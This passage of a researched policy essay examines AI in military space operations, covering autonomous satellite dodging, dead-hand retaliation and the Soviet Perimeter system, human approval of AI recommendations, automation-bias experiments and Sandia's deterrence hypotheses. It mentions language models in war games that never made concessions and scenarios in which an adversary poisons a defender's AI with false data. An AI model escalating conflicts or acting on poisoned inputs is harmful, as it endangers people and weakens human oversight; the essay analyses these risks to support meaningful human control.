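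Automatic dodging also depends on cooperation, because two satellites that both dodge could move into each other's way. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees that the other satellite will move first, well before the encounter, and that Starlink will act later if the risk remains. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither planned paths nor contact details. Even so, Starlink satellites already routinely dodge a rival's spacecraft without negotiation. They moved 1,057 times in the half-year to avoid one Chinese satellite, Yaogan-36 04C.

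A hostile operator could exploit a low threshold for automatic manoeuvres. It could make repeated close passes to force a satellite to waste fuel or interrupt its work, and watch the responses to learn where the satellite would go next. A military could limit the number of automatic manoeuvres, so that the satellite alerts a person after, for example, the third in a day. The person could then consider whether the passes were deliberate.

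Starlink's control software applies a narrow rule to a well-understood physical problem. The language models in the war games are a different kind of system, so Starlink's success is no reason to trust a language model with a satellite's thrusters, let alone a weapon.

### Weapons that fire automatically

Armed forces have also used automatic weapons for decades when an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. The Phalanx gun, a last line of defence on many warships, can detect, track and shoot at a missile without approval for each shot once the crew has put it in automatic mode. A correct shot normally kills nobody because the target is an incoming missile, but misidentifying a target can be fatal. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew.

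The nearest planned equivalent in orbit is the space-based interceptor, part of the US missile-defence programme Golden Dome. According to Military Times, companies won contracts in November 2025 for prototypes that would destroy a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. Officials expected to award further contracts in February 2026 for interceptors that would ram a missile as it coasts through space. General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, said in July 2025 that the technology Golden Dome needs already exists. But a prototype contract is far from a working weapon, and the public plans do not establish whether a person would have to approve each shot.

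There would be little time to ask one. Suppose that a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds and that sensors need 45 seconds to detect the launch and estimate its course. An interceptor 600 kilometres away, travelling at an average of 6 kilometres a second, would need another 100 seconds to reach it:

time to decide = 180 − 45 − 100 = 35 seconds

In 35 seconds, an officer could approve an interception but could hardly investigate whether the rocket was carrying a warhead or a civilian satellite. Commanders would probably have to authorise interceptions in advance, perhaps only for certain launch areas during a declared alert. The same interceptor might also be able to hit a satellite in low orbit. Permission to fire at a rising missile should not automatically cover attacks on satellites, because commanders usually have hours or days of warning when a satellite is approaching.

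### The argument for an automatic response

Retaliation becomes urgent if an attack could kill the leaders who would order it or destroy the forces that would carry it out. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) made this argument about nuclear weapons. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles later cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six. Russia also has cruise missiles that are hard to detect, and a Russian company has marketed a launcher that looks like a shipping container.

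Lowther and McGiffin argue that nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that it can't prevent retaliation. If missiles could arrive before the president had decided what to do, an enemy might think that a surprise attack would succeed. They therefore suggest that the president could decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

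They also consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but would have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike, which they call "antithetical to American values." Or it could place its own weapons close enough to give rivals equally little warning, hoping to push them into arms control, but that would fail if one nuclear power refused.

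The idea of commitment strengthens the argument. The economist Thomas Schelling showed during the Cold War that a government can sometimes gain by giving up its freedom to choose. After a devastating attack, retaliation can't bring back the dead and may provoke another attack, so a rational leader might decide against it. An enemy who expects this has less reason to hold back. A machine that nobody can switch off removes the leader's chance to reconsider, and an enemy who believes it will retaliate should be deterred from attacking.

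A simple model shows when this helps. An attack looks unattractive if

p × harm from retaliation > gain from the attack

where p is the probability of retaliation as the attacker sees it. If the gain is worth 10 and retaliation would cost 40, p has to be above 25%. An attacker who puts it at 10% will attack, and a machine that raises p to 90% will prevent that. But if the attacker already thinks retaliation is 50% likely, the machine adds no deterrence against this attack and brings its own risk of error. It is most useful when leaders have strong reasons not to carry out their threat, and those are also the cases in which an automatic response could do them the most damage.

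Lowther and McGiffin are more cautious than their title suggests. They acknowledge that AI often fails, and that a system can't learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as one learned Go. They expect AI to relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". They conclude that their main concern is for policymakers to recognise how little time a president might have, rather than whether the United States builds such a system.

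### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built something similar, but witnesses disagree about how automatic it was. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet nuclear forces could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. If sensors reported an attack, the leadership could issue a preliminary command that made it possible to send one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could also decide not to.

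Perimeter was a backup in case the leaders were dead or cut off. Its command missiles could send the launch order directly to individual silos. A reserve command post could start this process if it had received the preliminary command, confirmed nuclear explosions, and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost. It is unclear how much the officers there could decide for themselves, and whether a machine could have made the decision without them.

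"Dead Hand" sometimes means the whole of Perimeter and sometimes only an automatic trigger. Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s about a plan to activate an automatic mode in a period of tension and tell the adversary about it. The documents show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated this way. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told a Pentagon contractor that he and his staff had designed a trigger with light, radiation and seismic sensors. Two senior officials approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it, according to the interview summary in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

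Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that other interviews in the same study conflict. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but abandoned them as too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that an automatic trigger existed and that officials would activate it only in a crisis.

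Later accounts also differ. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes a Wired article in which Nicholas Thompson wrote that a high official would switch Perimeter on in a crisis, after which it would look for signs of nuclear explosions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising the same article, states that the final decision would pass to one man in a bunker with a launch button. RAND, a US research organisation, calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which could describe either a machine or an officer acting alone.

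The evidence for a person in the bunker is stronger because it includes documents as well as memories, and Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. But Podvig acknowledges that the Soviet record is fragmentary, and less is known about the present system. The blog Russian Defense Policy relays an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. He added that Russia would have few missiles left by the time Perimeter acted.

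Perimeter also served a different purpose from Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. As a reliable backup, it let Soviet leaders wait for proof of an attack without fearing that their deaths would prevent retaliation. Podvig cites a document suggesting that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Lowther and McGiffin want a system that acts faster and chooses the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat, which would give up the Soviet procedure's main safety advantage.

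### False alarms, bargaining and belief

O'Brien (2019) replied to Lowther and McGiffin's article within a month, arguing in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The history of false alarms is one reason to agree. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation and reported that the alarm was false. He is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war, though by Podvig's description of the procedure, leaders would still have had to issue a preliminary command and would normally have waited for explosions. A machine that launched on the warning alone would have bypassed both Petrov and those later safeguards.

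False warnings also put American forces on alert in 1979 and 1980, according to *Nuclear weapons AI and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a 2023 reconstruction based partly on declassified documents. Keeping fewer weapons on alert might not help much. Podvig (2006) argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that cutting each side's high-alert missiles to about 500 warheads would leave the risk from false alarms unchanged, because Russian forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike.

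An automatic system would have to be extraordinarily reliable to make war less likely. Suppose the chance of a deliberate attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and the machine would reduce it to zero. If a mistaken launch would be as disastrous as an attack, the machine is worthwhile only if it launches by mistake less than once in 1,000 years on average. Showing this from experience, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 years without a mistaken launch. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but that target doesn't prove the finished system is that reliable.

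Automatic retaliation also leaves less room for bargaining. A threat gives an opponent a reason to stop only if stopping will prevent the punishment. If one jammed satellite triggers a fixed response, the attacker has little reason to spare the second. The defender also cannot stop the response after receiving an apology or concluding that a malfunction was to blame. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single missile or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have considered it an accident. Designers could program a machine to pause and let people reconsider, but the attacker could then hope again that leaders would call off the retaliation.

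Finally, the commitment has to be known and believed. In the earlier example, the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 10% without a machine and needs to see it above 25% to be deterred. If the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine exists and will certainly respond, the overall probability is only 19%:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

That is too low to deter an enemy, although a belief that there is about a 17% chance the machine exists would be enough. Defenders of a dead hand can therefore argue that an enemy only has to suspect it exists, but it cannot deter anyone if it is kept completely secret.

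Perimeter is mixed evidence on this point. Podvig found that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, and he doubts that an explanation would have worked. American officials were sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson told former CIA director James Woolsey about the system, Woolsey replied that he hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that". But Lowther and McGiffin claim that after learning of Perimeter, the United States signalled that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, the system influenced American policy, but they don't say when this happened.

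Publicity would not settle the matter either. A government can announce a machine and even demonstrate it, but it can't easily prove that the machine has no hidden off switch. The government would have good reason to keep one, and the enemy would know that.

### Does the argument apply to satellites?

An attack on satellites would normally leave the government alive and most of its forces intact. Even if the government lost every weapon in orbit, it could still respond from the ground or outside space, an option that Hayden and colleagues include in their case of an anti-satellite attack. A dead hand is tempting when there may be nobody left to retaliate, and that danger is absent here. False alarms are also a worse problem, because a satellite can stop transmitting for many reasons and a third country might disguise its attack as someone else's.

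Missile-warning satellites are the hardest case. Their sudden loss could be the first step in a nuclear attack, and leaders might have only minutes to decide what to do. But the cause could also be a technical fault or a limited attack, and an automatic nuclear response would be the same in all three cases. More warning satellites, with ground radars as a second source, would give leaders a better chance of telling which had happened.

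Committing to automatic action can still be useful in space when the action is defensive. A state could announce that its satellites will dodge, switch frequencies and reroute traffic without waiting for orders. Hayden and colleagues expect reliable AI to make these responses more credible and an attack less likely to succeed. An enemy has little reason to doubt that a state would protect its own satellites, and can test the claim by briefly jamming one. If the machine makes a mistake, the state will probably lose only some fuel or a few minutes of service.

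## What does each role leave for people to decide?

People keep some decisions in every role AI plays, but AI changes what those decisions are and how much evidence people see when making them. For example, before an officer makes the final decision to approve a manoeuvre, software may have selected which objects appear on the screen, labelled them, estimated how much time is left and chosen which responses to list.

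### From sensor readings to a stop button

Suppose again that a foreign satellite starts moving towards a military communications satellite in geostationary orbit. If AI does the identification, the operator sees a display of tracked objects instead of the readings behind it. The software has already dropped readings that fit no orbit and changes too small to count as manoeuvres. Most of the dropped data is noise, and nobody could look through all of it, but operators can't question a reading they never see. People still decide, usually long before the satellite moves, where to point the sensors and how small a change the software should report.

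An AI classifier gives the operator a label such as "probable hostile approach", perhaps with a percentage. An analyst who checks the orbits and ownership records may notice that both satellites belong to the same mission, as with the German radar-mapping pair that confused PairWatch. An officer who sees only the label has to decide whether to believe it, and needs to know how the software tends to fail and how many of its alarms are false.

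Prediction leaves people to decide when to raise the alarm and how long to wait for better evidence, but it determines how much time they think they have. A commander who reads that a satellite will arrive in 36 hours may put off a decision until the next morning, without realising that the satellite, like Cosmos 2612, could arrive much sooner with a larger engine burn.

When AI proposes responses, people choose from its list. They can reject every option, but they may not notice that a good one is missing. The language models in Payne's war games never made a concession, so a leader who relied on their advice would have had to think of one unprompted.

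When AI directs the action, people make most of their decisions beforehand, when they set its rules. During the event they can at most interrupt the action, and to do so they must recognise in time that the rules were not written for the situation.

| Role | What people still decide | Typical failure | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Where to look and how small a change matters | Nobody reacts because the software filtered out the object | Inspect samples of discarded readings; keep one sensor feed outside the filter |
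| Classifying | Whether to believe the label | An officer accepts "hostile" without knowing that it rests on motion alone | Show the evidence, the owner and the likeliest harmless explanation beside the label |
| Predicting | When to act and how long to wait | A forecast that assumes no further burn makes staff wait too long | Show the earliest possible arrival as well as the most likely one |
| Proposing | Which option to take, if any | The best response is not on the list | Have staff write down their own option first; always list waiting and contacting the other side |
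| Acting | The limits beforehand, and whether to interrupt | An unforeseen event meets the conditions, and the order to stop comes too late | Cap the number of actions, set an expiry date and rehearse stopping the system |

These safeguards are untested in satellite operations. But most of them make people compare the AI system's output with something else, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research that found that independent checking is one of the most effective remedies for overreliance.

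Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that, in a perfect world, handing technical details to AI would also give people more time for larger choices, such as whether an action complies with the laws of war. An officer who no longer has to match thousands of tracks to a catalogue could spend the time calling the satellite's owner.

However, mistakes accumulate along the chain. Suppose that the system's identification, classification, prediction and list of options are each right 95% of the time, and that the errors are independent. All four would then be right only about 81% of the time:

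0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

An officer who checks only whether the recommended manoeuvre suits the reported threat could miss every mistake in the report itself.

### Where automation begins to choose actions

A framework from research on pilots and other operators helps show which of these tasks are riskiest to hand over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the decision stage, for example, a machine might list several options, recommend one, or choose one and proceed unless a person vetoes it.

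The five roles fit these stages fairly well. Identification starts with acquiring information but extends into analysis, because matching a track to a catalogue entry requires inference. Classification and prediction are analysis. Generating responses is part of selecting a decision, and directing action means carrying out that decision. A military could therefore automate its sensor processing almost completely and still leave the choice of response to its officers.

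Linda Onnasch and three colleagues examined the effects of such choices in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation in a task such as air traffic control or running an industrial process. The researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between this rank and each outcome. A correlation of +1 means that the outcome rose with every increase in automation, −1 that it fell with every increase, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern.

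| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Operators' awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it after the automation failed. This trade-off was stronger in six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action, where the correlation between automation and performance was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues recommend leaving people some part in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious. They suggest that choosing actions keeps people familiar with the situation, which makes it easier for them to take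 over.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because the individual results indicate that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1. The method also records the direction of a change but not its size, so a modest decline and a disastrous one can both produce −1. Jamieson and Skraaning have broader reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform in complex systems.

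In these experiments, a "breakdown" meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task themselves. A cyber attack that disabled planning software could put satellite operators in the same position, and those who had not planned a manoeuvre for a year might do it badly. A system that keeps running but gives a plausible wrong answer is a different problem, because nobody knows that they need to take over.

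### Do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong, will our leaders know?* describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders accept a rapid output as correct without checking it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

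*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

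Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Describing the AI system as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

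These figures do not directly measure automation bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own answers. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. The statistical models explained almost none of the variation in switching, so knowing someone's background in AI would be little help in predicting whether that person would switch.

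In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, adjusted for factors such as age, sex and practice scores.

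That is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference, because fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey and the public had taken it three years earlier. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was extensively tested, although this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An exaggerated claim from a supplier might have the same effect.

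Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. This probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 trials in total:

236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519

The 516 trials therefore seem to include trials where the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it would count as rejecting good advice.

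In other ways, the experiments may understate overreliance. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator may see the AI system's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Finally, the experiments could not detect failures to act when the system gives no alert, which are the main danger when AI filters sensor data.

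*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, tested 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used in targeting. According to the abstract quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's output reduced the aversion.

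Reducing aversion helps only if the recommendations deserve to be followed. Reluctance to approve a strike that could kill bystanders may be sound judgement, and an explanation that overcomes it could do harm. Kahn and colleagues also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. A test of explanations therefore has to measure whether they make people more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept bad advice.

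Other experiments found that people trusted AI too much even when deciding whether to kill in a simulation. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified targets and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. The robot's advice reduced their accuracy by about 20%. They were more willing to reverse a judgement that someone was an enemy than one that someone was a civilian ally. If satellite operators behaved the same way, an AI that wrongly called a satellite harmless would persuade them more easily than one that wrongly called it hostile. But operators may be less reluctant to jam or destroy an uncrewed satellite than to kill a person.

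None of these experiments involved satellite operators. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory argues that air and space battle managers face the same basic mental challenges. A member of the Space Force led the crew in the experiment she was describing, but Henley gives no error rates. Her claim is plausible for handling time pressure and large amounts of data. It is less convincing for judging intent, because researchers can check whether someone identified an aircraft's wing shape correctly but may never learn why a satellite approached.

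### What makes an approval meaningful?

The argument for a human in the loop is that a person can stop a mistake before it causes harm. An officer may know about an agreement that explains a satellite's approach, or realise that a response would ruin negotiations. Much policy relies on this argument. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not extend to AI that ranks courses of action. They blame the limited scrutiny of such systems on a flawed presumption that people remain in control.

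A person who must approve an AI's recommendation needs enough time to check it, not just read it, to have control over the decision. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a pilot who supervises a drone in combat and receives a rapid list of targets. One is a mislabeled civilian aircraft, which the pilot could overlook in the rush. In orbit, the most useful check may be a call to another government or a new image of an approaching satellite, either of which could take hours. An officer who has one minute to decide can only agree or refuse based on the evidence already on the screen.

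That evidence must come from more than one source. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov had reasons for doubt that did not depend on the warning satellites. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than the five missiles reported. His reasoning could have been wrong, since an enemy could begin with a small attack, but it gave him an independent check on the warning. An officer whose four displays all draw on one classifier has no such check, even if the displays agree.

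The officer also needs real authority to refuse. Horowitz and Kahn describe the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a series of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A crew may have the formal power to overrule a system and still learn in training that it should not. If refusing good advice would end an officer's career while approving bad advice would be excused as following procedure, most officers will approve whatever the system recommends. Kahn and colleagues note that when procedures require more trust than a system deserves, the error starts with the senior leaders who set those procedures.

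An operator needs more than time, independent evidence and authority. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, quoted by Lushenko (2026) in *AI, trust, and the war room*, says the operator also needs training and adequate information about the target, the system and the context, and that the system must be predictable, transparent, reliable and properly tested. Information about the target may be the hardest of these to obtain in orbit. Months of tracking did not establish why Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, and an officer who had to approve a response would have faced the same uncertainty.

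An approval rate can't show whether officers meet these conditions. An officer who approves 98 of 100 recommendations may be approving them without thought or may have an excellent AI system. Planting bad recommendations in exercises can distinguish the two cases. If officers approve the bad recommendations as often as the good ones, their review adds only delay.

### When human review makes things worse

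People can also introduce mistakes. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. Lushenko also cites research in which teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

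Whether review helps depends on how often the AI system is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell good advice from bad:

errors after review = a × (1 − c) + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches, and r is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer rejects. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of correct ones. If the AI system is wrong 30% of the time, review cuts the error rate to 9.5%. If the system is wrong only 3% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 5.5%. Review may also become less effective as the system improves, because people who rarely see a mistake tend to look less carefully.

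This counts all errors as equally bad, which is why it seems to support removing people once AI is good enough. Suppose instead that approving a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as refusing a justified one. If a refused justified strike counts as 1 unit of harm, a system that is wrong 3% of the time has an expected harm per recommendation of 0.30 without review and about 0.11 with it. The reviewer makes more mistakes in total but prevents most of the wrongful strikes.

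For an emergency dodge, however, wrongly refusing does more harm than wrongly approving. If it does ten times as much, the same reviewer raises the expected harm from 0.03 to about 0.49. People can do more good here by setting limits beforehand and examining the manoeuvres afterwards. An officer's approval is most valuable before a strike or other retaliation, when a mistaken refusal usually only causes a delay.

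## Do these roles strengthen deterrence or make escalation more likely?

AI could strengthen deterrence and also make escalation more likely, and the balance depends on the role. An attack is less attractive if the defender will see it coming and keep its satellites working. But a false threat label or a sudden, unexplained manoeuvre can convince the other side that it is under attack. Researchers have explored this with a diagram, war games and surveys, none of which measures AI's effect on deterrence in orbit.

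### The Sandia hypotheses

Hayden and colleagues focus on three properties of an AI system. Performance is how accurately and quickly it recognises and responds to threats. Vulnerability is its exposure to malfunctions and tampering, including false training data. Explainability is its ability to show the basis for its output in terms its audience understands, so a system may be explainable to an engineer but not to a foreign government.

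They propose four hypotheses. The first is that high performance makes deterrence more credible. The second is that high explainability also makes it more credible and helps the defender communicate, while low explainability raises the risk of escalation and makes the defender's actions look less legitimate to outsiders. The third is that high vulnerability reduces credibility. The fourth is that the balance between deterrence and escalation depends on how designers trade the three properties against one another. The table gives their estimates for four combinations.

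| Performance | Vulnerability | Explainability | Deterrence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Decreases | Increases |
| Low | High | High | Decreases | Decreases |
| High | Low | Low | Increases | Increases |
| High | Low | High | Increases | Decreases |

Hayden and colleagues chose four of the eight possible combinations of high or low performance, explainability and vulnerability. In those four, deterrence increases whenever vulnerability is low, and escalation increases whenever explainability is low. Performance has no separate effect, but the only low-performing system is also highly vulnerable, so the table can't show whether poor performance alone would weaken deterrence.

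### The feedback diagram

Hayden and colleagues then drew a causal loop diagram, a map of quantities joined by arrows that show which ones raise or lower others. Four of the quantities build up or decline over time. Country B is again the defender.

| Quantity | What raises it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence credibility | Effective responses and explainable AI | Lowers the rate of hostile threats |
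| Perception of hostile threats | Events that B judges hostile | Speeds up B's development of new capabilities |
| Space control capabilities | New capabilities, including those B develops by learning from past responses | Make responses more effective and attacks less rewarding |
| Outside perception of legitimacy | Clear communication and confidence in the response | Helps credibility hold down the rate of hostile threats |

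Suppose Country A interferes with one of Country B's satellites. In the deterrence loop, B quickly restores the service, its credibility grows, A expects to gain less from another attempt, and threats fall. In the escalation loop, B responds in a way that outsiders can't understand. Its response looks less legitimate, A becomes more hostile, and B sees more threats and builds more capabilities.

The strength of the response also matters. Hayden and colleagues draw on Intriligator and Brito's model of deterrence to argue that if B does nothing, A benefits and B loses credibility. A weak response leaves both sides in an unstable position, while an excessive one counts as escalation and may make A more hostile. A proportionate response is the most likely to restore mutual deterrence. A fast AI system therefore helps only if it also selects a proportionate response, and the war games with language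 models give little reason to expect that.

One loop in the diagram reduces tension and the other increases it. The outcome depends on which loop is stronger, and the diagram doesn't show which because it contains no numbers.

### Four versions of one scenario

Hayden and colleagues illustrate the hypotheses by describing one situation four times. In it, a satellite from Country A is trailing a national security satellite from Country B for unknown reasons.

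In the version with a reliable, explainable system, the AI detects early that a satellite is trailing B's and identifies A as the owner. A person then orders a slight course change as a test. A's satellite continues on its way, and the two do not meet again. A has seen that B can respond, so B gains credibility and legitimacy.

In the version with a reliable but unexplainable system, A's satellite follows B's, and the AI's second manoeuvre brings B's satellite close to another of A's. A stops trailing B's satellite but raises its alert level, which Hayden and colleagues count as both more deterrence and more escalation.

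The other two versions involve deception. In one, A feeds false data to B's AI, a high-performing but unexplainable system, which then predicts that the satellites will drift apart. Commercial trackers then publicly report the trailing. After its data is corrected, the AI moves B's satellite, again close to another of A's, and A raises its alert level. Deterrence falls and escalation rises. In the last version, B's AI is weaker but explainable, and A interferes with its sensors and poisons its data. The AI makes a similar manoeuvre late, but also sends a message explaining it. B loses credibility for its slow response, but the explanation limits the escalation.

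An unexplained dodge can look like a threat because the two governments have different information. B knows that it is moving away from a satellite. A's trackers see a military satellite change its orbit and come close to one of theirs, and orbital data do not show whether B meant to avoid the first satellite or approach the second. Observers of Cosmos 2612 had the same problem. If A uses a classifier that looks for close approaches, the classifier may well raise an alarm.

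In this situation, A needs a flight plan from B. If B announces where its satellite will pass and when it will leave, A can check the announcement against its own tracking. B could send this plan even if nobody understood how the AI had chosen the manoeuvre, as long as the satellite then followed it. Explainability in Hayden and colleagues' sense matters more inside Country B, where officers who don't know why the system moved the satellite can hardly vouch for what it will do next. Even a good explanation can't fully reassure A, because a state preparing an attack would also claim to be dodging.

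### How far the scenarios support the hypotheses

The scenarios illustrate the hypotheses but do not test them, because Hayden and colleagues wrote both the events and the outcomes. Comparing the two reliable systems does not isolate the effect of explainability, because other things change too. In the explainable version a person chooses the response, while in the unexplainable one the AI carries out its own plan. A also continues on its way in one version and follows in the other. The escalation could therefore come from the missing human decision or from A's persistence.

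The scoring is also inconsistent. In both versions with an unexplainable system, A stops trailing and raises its alert level, but Hayden and colleagues record increased deterrence when B's system was reliable and decreased deterrence when A had deceived it. The difference may be that B looked incompetent in the second case, but that is a judgement about A's opinion of B rather than A's actions.

For the reliable, explainable system, the stated outcome is "Deterrence and escalation decrease." This contradicts the table, where deterrence increases, and the preceding description, where B's credibility grows. The wording is probably a mistake, and the intended meaning must be that only escalation decreases.

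Hayden and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram represents only one side's decision-making and contains no explicit model of how anyone decides. They did not run it as a simulation. They propose a later version with two or more actors, each using a different AI system, and want to confirm with other AI users that performance, vulnerability and explainability are the right properties to study.

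The diagram models only one side's decisions, and this limitation matters most for the arms race. When B builds new capabilities, the diagram shows that B's satellites become harder to attack. A may see those capabilities as a new threat and build more of its own, as China and Russia might after the American announcement of September 2026. Hayden and colleagues mention this possibility, but the diagram cannot show how far such a race would go.

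Their main recommendation is that spacefaring states agree on minimum levels of performance and explainability, and on a level of vulnerability they all understand and share. The agreement on vulnerability would be hard to carry out, because a government that told rivals how easily they could deceive its AI would be helping them do it.

### Is there still a trade-off between performance and explainability?

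According to Hayden and colleagues, the best combination in the table (high performance, low vulnerability and high explainability) was not technically feasible in 2020. They relied on a rule of thumb that the most capable learning methods are the hardest to explain. Their scenario doesn't follow this rule closely, because its reliable, explainable system recognises the trailing satellite with supervised classification, which the rule associates with lower performance and higher vulnerability.

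More recent work suggests that the trade-off between performance and explainability is often small. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a "black box" model scored 0.917 on AUROC, the measure Kwon and Yoon used for PairWatch, while an interpretable model, whose workings people can inspect, scored 0.900. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-research tasks, in which interpretable models were only somewhat less accurate. It also covers research by Bell and colleagues that found no direct trade-off in policy problems.

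Another option is to keep the complex model and build a simpler one that imitates it. *NeuroRule* (2026) describes a method that turns neural networks into sets of readable rules, and its results also challenge the supposed trade-off. But the rules were less accurate when the method used only synthetic data than when it used real samples. That is a concern for threat detection in orbit, where most hostile examples are simulated.

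A simple imitation may also misrepresent the system it explains, as *Improving Explanations* (2026) warns. *Evaluating Explanation Methods* describes an error in its own software, caught during development, that reversed every explanation. The software read the wrong entry in an explanation tool's output, so a factor that raised the prediction appeared to lower it. A military that missed a similar error could give a foreign government a clear and sincere but false account of why its satellite had moved.

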